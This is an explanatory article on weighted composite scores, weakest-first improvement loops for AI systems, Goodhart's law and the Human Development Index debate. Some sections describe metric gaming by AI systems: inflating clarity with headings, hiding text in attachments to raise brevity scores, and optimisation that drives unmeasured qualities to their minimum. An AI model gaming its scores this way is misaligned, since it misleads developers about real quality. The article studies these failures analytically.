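# Improving a weighted composite score through its weakest component: how quality is traded away and what per-component floors prevent

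## What is a composite score, and what does it mean to fix its weakest component?

A composite score is a single number computed from several sub-scores, usually as their weighted average. Universities combine exam and coursework marks into a final grade, the United Nations ranks countries by human development, and developers of AI systems have a second model mark each answer on several qualities and then add up the marks. Each sub-score is a component of the composite and measures one quality. The composite stands in for a broader underlying quality, such as how good an answer is or how far a country has come in using technology. The underlying quality includes aspects that no component measures, because they are hard to measure or nobody thought of them.

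The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard manual for building composite scores. It deals with indices that compare countries, and cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them. The handbook says that a single number is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and attracts public attention. It also warns that a composite whose construction is not transparent "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions", and that leaving out whatever is difficult to measure can lead to bad policy.

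### From sub-scores to one number

Raw measurements rarely come in the same unit. The handbook's worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, among them patents per head, mean years of schooling and the share of high- and medium-technology products in exports. Nobody can sensibly add these as they stand. Normalisation converts them to a common scale first. One frequent method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range:

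normalised value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The lowest performer then gets 0 and the highest gets 1, or 100 if scores are multiplied by 100. Where less is better, the formula subtracts the value from the maximum instead. Suppose a system's answers vary between 100 and 600 words and its developers want them short. An answer of 400 words then gets (600 − 400) / 500 = 0.4, or 40 out of 100 for brevity, and an answer of 200 words gets 80. Other methods express each value as a distance from the mean in standard deviations, as a rank, or as a distance from a reference case. With AI systems, the judge often handles this step by marking each answer on every criterion in a list, called a rubric, using a scale that the developers fixed beforehand.

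Next come the weights. If the components are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the composite is

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Most composite indicators weight all their variables equally. The OECD handbook treats this as a choice too, since weights are value judgements whichever method produces them. Equal weights can also favour topics that have more indicators. If three indicators cover education and one covers health, education gets three quarters of the total weight.

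An example with fictional figures makes the terms concrete. A system writes answers to users' questions, and its developers score the answers from 0 to 100 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and brevity. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three has 0.2. The first version gets 80 for accuracy, 75 for completeness, 70 for clarity and 40 for brevity, so its composite is

0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 + 15 + 14 + 8 = 69.0

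A weighted sum allows compensation, in which a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another. The weights determine how many points of one component offset a point lost on another. One point of accuracy moves the composite by 0.4 and one point of brevity moves it by 0.2, so two points of brevity offset one point of accuracy. This ratio is the same everywhere on the scale, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 79 lowers the composite by as much as a fall from 30 to 29.

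The handbook describes an inconsistency between what people intend weights to do and what weights do. Makers of an index usually think of a weight as a measure of importance. In a weighted sum, however, the weights determine how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. A developer who gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity may mean that accuracy should come first, but the score still rises when a one-point loss in accuracy comes with a gain of more than two points in brevity.

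Compensation can hide serious weaknesses in real indices. In the handbook's country profiles, Finland scores 74 out of 100 on the Technology Achievement Index but only 19 on patents. Its scores of 100 for telephones, electricity and university enrolment more than make up for the shortfall, and the plain mean of all eight indicators is 74.5. Japan scores 70 overall, with 100 on patents and 21 on internet use. Judged by their totals alone, the two countries seem to be in much the same position, but the indicators point to nearly opposite weaknesses.

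### Goodhart's law

A composite score that describes quality well may stop doing so once someone tries to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is very large.

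Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They separate four variants by mechanism:

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
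- Causal: an intervention to raise the proxy itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy and so causes the collapse.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone, even though height and skill correlate only imperfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant that is close to the answer-writing system. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. If a model that predicts quality learns to rely on length, a system that optimises against its predictions will produce longer answers that are no better. A brevity score carries the same risk for shorter answers. People who know a subject well can often explain it briefly, but deleting sentences does not improve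 a writer's knowledge of the subject.

Adding components to a score helps because it leaves less of the underlying quality unmeasured. But Manheim and Garrabrant, who work with a single metric for simplicity, note that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics. Developers also often optimise against much less than they ask for. Instructions to an AI system commonly demand a set format, citations and a short answer all at once, while the metric, as *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) points out, typically scores only one requirement, most often correctness.

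### The improvement loop

A common way to raise a composite score is to work on its lowest component. The procedure is to score the current version, pick the component with the lowest score, make one change that should raise it, score again, keep the change if the composite went up or revert it if not, and repeat. Picking the lowest component each time is the weakest-first rule. Language models have made the procedure easy to repeat, since one model can propose the change and another can judge the result, so the cycle can run many times without a person in it.

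OpenAI's *Iterate on difficult problems*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, recommends combining deterministic checks, which a script can compute, with rubric scores from a language model for qualities such as readability or resemblance to a reference image. The agent evaluates the current baseline, identifies the biggest failure mode, makes one focused change to address it, runs the evaluation again, logs the scores and whether the change helped, and repeats the process until it meets the thresholds. It makes one change at a time because otherwise it couldn't tell which change moved the score.

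The guidance also includes a stopping rule, which is that the agent should continue until the overall score and the language-model judge's average score are both above 90%. Requiring both is stricter than requiring one, but each is an aggregate, so a weak component can still go unnoticed. Under the weights of the answer-writing system, an accuracy of 76 with full marks on everything else gives a composite of 90.4 and a plain average of 94. If a language model judged all four components, the loop would stop there, even though accuracy would be lower than when it started.

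OpenAI tells the agent to find the biggest failure mode "from the scores and artifacts", and never tells it to pick the lowest sub-score. The artifacts are the outputs themselves, such as a generated image or a page layout, and OpenAI wants the agent to inspect them directly because they can show what the score missed. An agent that follows this advice might read the answers, notice a few confident falsehoods and work on accuracy, even with brevity at 40. The step "Identify lowest-scoring dimension" appears in a later blog post, *Scored Improvement Loops with Codex CLI*, which presents the pattern as OpenAI's. OpenAI is also more lenient about reverting than the five-step version above, since it has the agent return to an earlier version only if the new one is clearly worse in its scores or artifacts.

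Other loops do start with the worst component. *Self-Improvement Loop*, the documentation of an evaluation tool for AI agents, describes an eight-phase cycle. The tool tests an agent on categories of questions, such as the order of events or exact numbers, and ranks the categories from worst to best by average score. The loop ends if every category scores at least 70%, the default threshold. Otherwise, a language model proposes the smallest code change that might fix the worst category, a second model call generates arguments against the proposal, and three model reviewers vote on it. If at least two accept, the tool applies the change and repeats the test. The developers report that their own agent's score rose from 83.2% to 96.6% over five rounds, but this result has not been independently checked.

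The documentation is inconsistent about the last phase of this cycle, the decision to keep or revert a change. In the code, the tool reverts a change if some category has fallen by more than 5 percentage points and no category has gained at least 5, so a large gain in one category can offset a large fall in another. But in the sample run on the same page, a change raises numerical precision from 62% to 70% and lowers source attribution from 80% to 72%, and the tool reverts it because the 8-point fall is more than 5. The rule in the code would have kept the change. The documentation therefore contains two different policies on such trade-offs, apparently without its developers having noticed.

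*Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (Ravisankar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thumbtack, an American marketplace for local services, generates the lists of preferences from which plumbers, photographers and other professionals choose the jobs they want. The loop has been in production since April 2026 and covers 132 occupations. A judge model scores each list on six criteria that add up to 15 points. In every round, an editor model ranks these criteria, together with a measure of how well the list covers the company's old request forms, and selects the lowest one that it has not targeted in the previous two rounds. It then makes one edit to the prompt that generates the list. The edit stays only if the composite improves. Objections from seven other model critics enter the composite as weighted penalties, but none of these critics has a veto, though people review the final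 list before it goes live.

This case also shows why normalisation matters for choosing the target as well as for calculating the total. Three of the six criteria have a maximum of 3 points and three have a maximum of 2. Ranking by raw averages would put a perfect 2 out of 2 below a mediocre 2.1 out of 3, and the editor would use its rounds on criteria already at their maximum.

Developers also vary how the loop decides whether to keep an edit. In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, the loop targets a chosen subset of rubric dimensions and accepts or reverts each edit based only on that subset's composite score, so losses in other dimensions don't affect the decision. In Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a developer makes the final decision after seeing what improved and what regressed in each dimension.

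In the answer-writing system, the weakest-first rule selects brevity, at 40. The loop edits the instructions so that typical answers shrink from 400 words to 200, and then scores the new version:

| Component | Weight | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | +40 |
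| Composite | | 69.0 | 72.0 | +3.0 |

The loop keeps the change because the composite rose by 3 points, even though accuracy, the component with the largest weight, fell by 6. A floor is a minimum level for one component, and gains in other components can't make up for falling below it.

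## Is the lowest sub-score the right one to work on?

The loop worked on brevity because its score of 40 was the lowest of the four. Whether this was the best use of the effort depends on how the composite combines its components and how hard each one is to raise. In a weighted average, one more point on a component adds the same amount to the composite whether that component's score is low or high, so a low score is not by itself a reason to work on a component first. Under other ways of combining scores, points on a low component raise the composite more, and in the extreme case only points on the lowest component count.

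### Weighted averages

In a weighted average, raising component i by one point always raises the composite by the component's weight, wᵢ. If an hour of work on the component gains gᵢ points, that hour adds wᵢ × gᵢ to the composite, so the best component to work on is the one with the highest product. The component's current score, sᵢ, isn't in the product, so it matters only if low scores are easier to raise than high ones, making gᵢ larger where sᵢ is small.

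That is plausible, since the first fixes to a neglected quality tend to be the easy ones. Suppose an hour of work on any component of the answer-writing system closes a tenth of its gap to 100. Brevity, at 40, then gains 6 points an hour, and accuracy, at 80, gains 2. After weighting, an hour on brevity adds 1.2 to the composite, against 0.8 for accuracy, 0.6 for clarity and 0.5 for completeness. The lowest score is therefore the best one to work on at first. Once brevity reaches 60, an hour on accuracy adds just as much. Beyond that point accuracy is the better target, although brevity remains the lowest score until it passes 70. If every component gained the same number of points per hour, accuracy would be the best target from the start.

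A component's weight alone is no better a guide than its level, because the weight doesn't measure how much the component influences the total. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If publication scores have a variance of 7 across staff and the other two scores each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. A component that hardly varies offers little room to raise the total, even if its weight is large.

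Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen (2015), in *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*, describe a case in which working on the worst component improves the composite less than working on another. A hospital records three types of harmful event. Type A happens to 20 of the 100 patients at risk of it, type B to 40 of 60, and type C to 20 of 40. The composite is the plain average of the three rates, 0.456, and lower is better. Type B has the worst rate, at 67%, and preventing ten type B events would lower the composite to 0.400. Preventing ten type C events would lower it to 0.372, because fewer patients are at risk of type C, so each prevented event lowers that rate more.

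This result assumes that preventing each event takes the same effort. If the hospital redesigns its procedures instead, Shwartz and colleagues think it may be more reasonable to assume an equal percentage reduction for each type. Halving type B would then lower the composite by 0.11, halving type C by 0.08 and halving type A by 0.03, so type B, the worst component, would be the best target. The two calculations use the same rates and weights and differ only in their assumption about effort.

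Some developers estimate the gain from each fix directly. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores how economically organisations use paid AI models. It compares an organisation with high-performing peers on each component, converts the gap into dollars where possible, and ranks the fixes by estimated saving. For the lowest-scoring of the 39 organisations, the largest estimated saving was about $72,150, from moving work to cheaper models, followed by about $27,260 from better reuse of stored input. These estimates are rough, and the larger one treats all use of expensive models as waste, even for tasks that need them. Working on the lowest sub-score first requires no such estimates, which is a good part of its appeal.

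### Geometric means and minimums

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the components instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

For the first version of the answer-writing system, G is 66.9, a little below the weighted average of 69.0. The logarithm of G is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, and one more point on component i raises the logarithm of sᵢ by about 1/sᵢ. The point therefore raises G by about

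G × wᵢ / sᵢ

Dividing by the score makes low components count for more. A point of accuracy is worth 66.9 × 0.4 / 80 = 0.33, and a point of brevity is worth the same, 66.9 × 0.2 / 40 = 0.33, because brevity has half the weight and half the score. If brevity were below 40, a point of it would be worth more than a point of accuracy.

If the composite is the lowest score, the weights have no effect. Each point added to brevity raises the composite by one point, and raising any other score alone doesn't change it. Once brevity reaches 70, the same score as clarity, both have to rise to raise the composite further.

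| Component | Score | Worth of a point: weighted average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Completeness | 75 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Clarity | 70 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Brevity | 40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |

All three rules belong to one family, the generalised mean, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, take as the starting point for their survey of methods. With weights that add up to 1, it is

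M = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, M is the weighted average. As p approaches 0, M becomes the geometric mean, because s^p is then close to 1 + p × ln s. As p becomes more negative, the term for the lowest score grows relative to the others, and in the limit M equals the minimum. A point on component i is worth wᵢ × (M/sᵢ)^(1−p). In the running example, a point of accuracy is therefore worth 2^p times as much as a point of brevity. That is twice as much under the average, the same under the geometric mean, half as much at p = −1 and nothing under the minimum. Choosing p means deciding how strongly to prioritize work on low scores.

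A lower p gives more weight to the lowest component, which may not be the most important one. The edit that made the answers shorter but less accurate raised the average by 3.0 points. It would have raised the geometric mean by 4.7, from 66.9 to 71.7, and the minimum by 20.

### The Human Development Index

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean led to a public dispute in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index from the first to the second. The index, which gives equal weight to normalised scores for life expectancy, education and income per head, had used the arithmetic mean since 1990.

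*Measuring Wellbeing* (Klugman and Kovacevic, 2011) explains why the formula changed. Klugman was director and Kovacevic head of statistics at the UNDP office responsible for the index, though the paper does not represent UNDP's official views. The old formula gave each dimension the same priority whatever its level. Klugman and Kovacevic think that people can partly make up for a weakness in one dimension with strength in another, but that they need a basic level of each to benefit from the rest. For example, schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. The geometric mean is a compromise between an average, which allows unlimited compensation, and a minimum, which allows none. *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (Rodriguez, 2010), written by the head of research at the same office, adds the case of a country after an HIV epidemic. Such a country should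 give health more emphasis than before, which the old formula ruled out.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that followed. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculates how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy and leave the index unchanged. The amount is about $9,000 a year in the richest countries and $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average annual income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise its index.

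The rule G × wᵢ / sᵢ explains this result. Income enters the index as a logarithm, on a scale from a minimum of $163 to a maximum of $108,211. Zimbabwe had an income per head of $176, which gives it an income score of about 0.01 out of 1. Dividing by such a small score makes every extra dollar count enormously, so a year of life is worth little in comparison. With Y for income, L for life expectancy and 20 years as the minimum life expectancy, the value of a year works out at

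Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

An arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums would value a year at about 10% of income in every country. In Zimbabwe that is $18, which is still very little money but 35 times as much.

Rodriguez, who had answered an earlier version of the argument, denies that such figures measure the value of anything. He says the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do with their lives, and not welfare. He explains the ratio of 17,000 to 1 between the highest and lowest valuations of a year by arguing that extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country and a great deal in a poor one. He also argues that anyone who wants low scores to count for more has to accept such lopsided exchange rates.

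Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replies that a trade-off is just the ratio of two marginal weights, and that nobody can assess an index without knowing it. He adds that diminishing returns to income explain only part of the fall in the value of longevity, because the change of formula also lowered the weight on longevity itself in poor countries. The arithmetic supports this. With the logarithm of income and an arithmetic mean, longevity would be valued 460 times as highly in the richest country as in the poorest, matching the ratio of their incomes. The geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of about 37.

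Ravallion doesn't defend the old formula. He prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty that also limits compensation but has less extreme exchange rates. Rodriguez objects that Ravallion gives no ethical reason for treating income differently in this index. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, Chakravarty's indices have the more sensible trade-offs, but the Human Development Index produces the more sensible rankings.

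Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean because he thinks a year of life should count equally in every country. He shows that a geometric mean can also hide progress. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0 on the three dimensions and raises the 0.5 to 0.8, its geometric mean stays at 0, while its arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. He also cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, with its schooling and income unchanged, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that some dependence between the dimensions reflects the importance of balanced development and doesn't undermine the priority of lives in poor countries. UNDP has kept the geometric mean.

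Because income was Zimbabwe's weakest component, the new index put nearly all the value on it, as the weakest-first rule would. How well this works depends on whether the zero point of each scale is meaningful. Klugman and Kovacevic regard the minimums as subsistence levels, below which they would not expect a society to survive, and concede that the choice of minimums matters under the new formula. For Zimbabwe, a minimum income of $100 instead of $163 would make a year of life worth more than seven times as much.

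The scale can even change which component scores lowest. If the answer-writing system's developers had scored brevity on a range from 100 to 1,200 words instead of 100 to 600, a 400-word answer would get 73 points instead of 40. Clarity would then be the lowest component at 70, and the loop would have targeted it instead of length.

### A smooth minimum in a fusion controller

Training an AI system on a composite raises the same choice. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller has to bring the plasma's current, density, position and shape to their targets together. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward at every step. Each component of the reward lies between 0 and 1 and falls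 as the distance from its target grows.

The researchers used a smooth minimum instead of adding up the components because "a plain weighted sum lets the policy trade one objective for another". The policy is how the controller chooses actions. A smooth minimum is a weighted average in which a component with score r gets a weight proportional to e^(−5r), so the lowest score counts most. With scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40, as in the answer-writing system, the weights are 9%, 11%, 15% and 65%, and the reward is 0.519. This calculation doesn't take into account how important developers consider accuracy.

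According to the researchers, this formula rewards only improvements in the objective that is currently worst, so a fully trained controller will meet all its targets to a similar degree. But the reward can also fall when a component improves. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the reward falls from 0.519 to 0.514, because accuracy loses some of its weight and most of that goes to brevity. The same happens with any component that is more than 0.2 above the reward, so training on this formula slightly encourages a system to make its best components worse. A generalised mean with a negative p also concentrates on the worst component, but it always rises when a component improves.

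The controller brought the plasma into the intended configuration, in which the magnetic field steers the plasma's edge away from the wall, in 86% of 1,024 simulated tests, and held it there to the end in 58%. These tests used only the smooth minimum, so they don't show whether a weighted sum would have done worse. Part of the reward does work like a sum, because the researchers add a bonus of 1 to the smooth minimum for reaching the intended configuration. They knew that the controller might briefly let other targets slip to get the bonus. Around the transition the controller did stretch the plasma well beyond the requested shape, although the researchers argue that this may also help keep the plasma stable.

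### Picking the unluckiest score

So far the sub-scores have been exact, but measured scores contain error. A test uses only a sample of the possible questions, and a language model may mark the same answer differently on two occasions. Suppose that five components all have a true score of 70 and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. None of the components is weaker than the others, but one reading will still be the lowest. On average, the lowest of five such readings is 1.16 standard deviations below the true score:

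70 − 1.16 × 5 = 64.2

The loop picks this component, makes an edit and measures again. The new error is independent of the old one, so the expected reading is 70, an apparent gain of 5.8 points even if the edit did nothing.

A sub-score can be low because the component is weak or because the measurement error happened to be negative, and choosing the lowest one selects for both. The error usually won't be as negative at the next measurement, so the score tends to rise even if the component hasn't improved, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

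If the loop rescores all five components, the composite doesn't rise on average, because the other four readings were a little too high and fall back by about 1.5 points each. The false gain then appears only in the edited component's record, where it can persuade developers that a useless edit worked. If the loop saves money by rescoring only the edited component, the false gain enters the composite too. With equal weights, it adds 5.8 / 5, or about 1.2 points, which is enough for a rule that accepts any increase to keep the edit.

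Even with error of this size, brevity was clearly the weakest component of the answer-writing system, because it scored 30 points below the next one. Clarity and completeness are only 5 points apart, at 70 and 75, and a single measurement of each would put them in the wrong order about one time in four. The risk of choosing the wrong component is greater when components are measured on samples of different sizes. If an AI agent answers 70% of questions correctly in every category, its measured score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points in a category with 100 questions and 14.5 points in a category with 10. A loop that always works on the lowest-scoring category will therefore often pick the smallest one.

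Before choosing which component to work on, developers can score the two or three lowest again on new questions. Marking the same answers a second time is not enough, because it evens out the judge's inconsistency but not the luck of which questions were asked. Once developers have chosen the weakest component, they should score it again before editing it and use only that score as the baseline. Averaging it with the 64.2 that led to the choice would give a baseline of 67.1 and leave half of the false gain.

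When new measurements are expensive, developers can take more care with the ones they have. Averaging four readings of every component from the start halves the error, which also halves the false gain, to 2.9 points. Shwartz and colleagues describe shrinkage estimators, which pull each reading towards the overall average, more strongly when there is less data behind it. A hospital with few patients then doesn't come last merely because of a bad month. They note that this makes scores more precise but less transparent, since a hospital can no longer work out its published score from its own records.

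## How can fixing one component make the whole worse?

Once the loop has edited the weakest component, it has to decide whether to keep the edit. In the basic version it keeps the edit if the composite rises. With Δᵢ for the change in component i, the acceptance test is

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ > 0

Only the sum has to be positive, so individual components can fall. If component k gains d points and only component j loses any, the edit passes as long as j loses less than

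(wₖ / wⱼ) × d

In the answer-writing system, brevity gained 40 points and has half the weight of accuracy, so its gain could have offset a fall in accuracy of up to 20 points, from 80 to 60. In the actual edit, brevity and clarity together added 8.4 points to the composite, while accuracy and completeness subtracted 5.4, for a net gain of 3.0. Accuracy could have fallen another 7.5 points before the edit stopped raising the composite.

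The weakest-first rule makes large trade-offs between components more likely, because a low component has the most room to gain. Brevity, at 40, could still add 12 points to the composite, more than any other component despite its low weight, and all 12 could offset losses elsewhere.

Many rubrics for AI systems use criteria that an answer either meets or fails, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a warning about a dangerous drug interaction has a weight of 5 and six details of presentation have a weight of 1 each. An answer with all six details but no warning scores higher than one with the warning and none of the details.

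### Weights as exchange rates

Weights act as exchange rates between components, even when people choose them to express importance. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common method in which experts distribute 100 tokens among the components according to importance. Their allocation also sets how many points of one component make up for losing a point of another, although nobody asks the experts what that number should be.

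Published rankings, like the dean's equal weights, often fail to give components the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much the variation in the total would shrink, on average, if that component stayed fixed. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only 9% of the combined influence of the six components. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four had about the same influence because they were strongly correlated. For four of the five weighted averages the researchers examined, no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the stated weights implied.

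These figures compare universities or countries, while an improvement loop compares versions of one system, but there too a component affects the decision by its weight multiplied by its change. Accuracy had twice the weight of brevity, yet brevity contributed 8 points to the sum against accuracy's 2.4 because its score changed much more. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) tested the same effect on rubric scores from judge models. Weights that reflected the official importance of each criterion gave worse results than equal weights in four of ten settings, and the same results in two.

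### A shared budget

Improving one component can make another worse when both depend on the same limited resource. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The paper's opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the skills tested. In the model, pay both encourages effort and influences how workers divide it among tasks.

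Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor who renovates a home. Finishing on time is measurable, while courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor completely neglects the unmeasured part. The model assumes that people do some work willingly for a fixed fee and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. With a bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on the deadline pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor moves every hour to the deadline and the job loses all its value. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

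This conclusion depends on effort being freely transferable between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat a more general case, in which tasks can help each other. If the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on task 2 rises with effort on task 1, and C₂₂ is how fast it rises with effort on task 2. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less than the measured task's value. If the tasks are equally valuable and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate is half the task's value. If practising basic skills makes advanced skills easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be higher than the task's value.

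With an AI system, the limited resource may be running time, the developers' hours or the length of an answer, and one component's score can fall even though the composite includes it. Suppose that answers are limited to 200 words, and that completeness has a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 0.4. Twenty words that cover another part of the question add 4 points of completeness, which raises the composite by 0.8. Twenty words that explain when an answer doesn't apply add 1.5 points of accuracy, which raises it by 0.6. An edit that moves 100 words from accuracy to completeness therefore raises completeness by 20 points, lowers accuracy by 7.5 and raises the composite by 1. The composite rises even though accuracy has twice the weight, because the same number of words adds more than twice as many points to completeness.

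### Components in direct conflict

A larger budget can't resolve every trade-off, since some components conflict by definition. On the developers' scale, adding 20 words lowers brevity by 4 points. Completeness has the same weight as brevity, so a 20-word sentence that affects only these two has to add more than 4 points of completeness to stay in the answer. A safety warning that few readers need may add less than that on average, in which case the loop would delete it. Good editing can remove words that carry no information, but after that every additional fact makes the answer longer.

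Such conflicts can show up in past scores. Paruolo and colleagues read negative correlations between components as a sign of trade-offs, for example when economic performance comes at an environmental cost. In the Sustainable Society Index, which covers 151 countries, the lowest correlation between any two of the five components is −0.62. This doesn't prove that any one country must sacrifice one component for another, because countries differ in many other ways. A loop's own log is better evidence. If most logged edits that raised brevity also lowered completeness, the two probably conflict in that system.

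When components conflict, the weakest-first rule can also alternate between the same two edits. After the edit, completeness is lowest at 60, so the next step is to add text. Adding 200 words would restore the original answers, and brevity would again be lowest at 40.

The acceptance test prevents this complete reversal, because the composite would fall from 72.0 to 69.0. If scores are exact and the loop accepts only increases, it can never return to an earlier version, but it can still alternate between lengthening and shortening answers. Suppose it adds back 60 words, which lowers brevity by 12 points but raises completeness by 14 and accuracy by 1. The composite rises to 72.8, brevity is again the lowest component at 68, and the next round goes back to shortening answers.

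Weaker tests allow the full cycle. A loop that checks only the component it is working on will accept the longer answers, then the shorter ones, and so on indefinitely. Measurement error has a similar effect. If each sub-score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two measured composites has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Returning to the original version would then look like a gain about one time in five, even though it is a true loss of 3 points. Thumbtack's loop doesn't target the same criterion again for two rounds, which slows such a cycle but doesn't resolve the conflict.

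Some rubrics also reward adding content more than avoiding mistakes. According to the judge-model instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), rubrics usually list many things an answer should contain and few that it should avoid, because nobody can list all the ways to go wrong. Each extra sentence might meet another criterion, so answers become padded and error-prone. The judge is therefore instructed to raise the weights of the few prohibitions, so that breaking one loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the content criteria that the prohibition is meant to counterbalance. This deliberately changes the exchange rate and requires someone to estimate how much an answer could gain from padding.

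### A higher reading without better quality

A score can also rise while the quality it measures stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in their model, since workers may be able to influence a performance measure through activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounts. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her rating.

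Suppose the judge in the answer-writing system gives higher clarity marks to answers with headings and bullet points. Adding a line to the instructions that asks for this formatting then raises the clarity score from 70 to 80 and the composite by 2 points, although readers understand the answers no better. A developer who compares gains per hour will prefer this change to rewriting confusing explanations, which takes longer and may raise the score by less.

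The headings may be harmless, but the false gain has two side effects. If the same edit also makes the answers less accurate, the extra 2 points can hide a fall of nearly 5 points in accuracy. Clarity also now appears to be one of the stronger components, so the weakest-first rule selects others even though the explanations are as confusing as before. Brevity scores can be inflated in similar ways. If the developers count only the words in the main text, the system can improve its score by moving half its answer into an attachment.

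### Losses that no component measures

When components compete for a budget or conflict with each other, the sub-scores show the loss, but qualities outside the composite can get worse without changing any sub-score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when this makes optimisation harmful overall. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the score given to an AI system includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the system from increasing all of them indefinitely.

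If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the score ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. That would increase the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, which represents limits on users' attention and space on the screen. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.8 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the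 system raises the score, the values develop as follows:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
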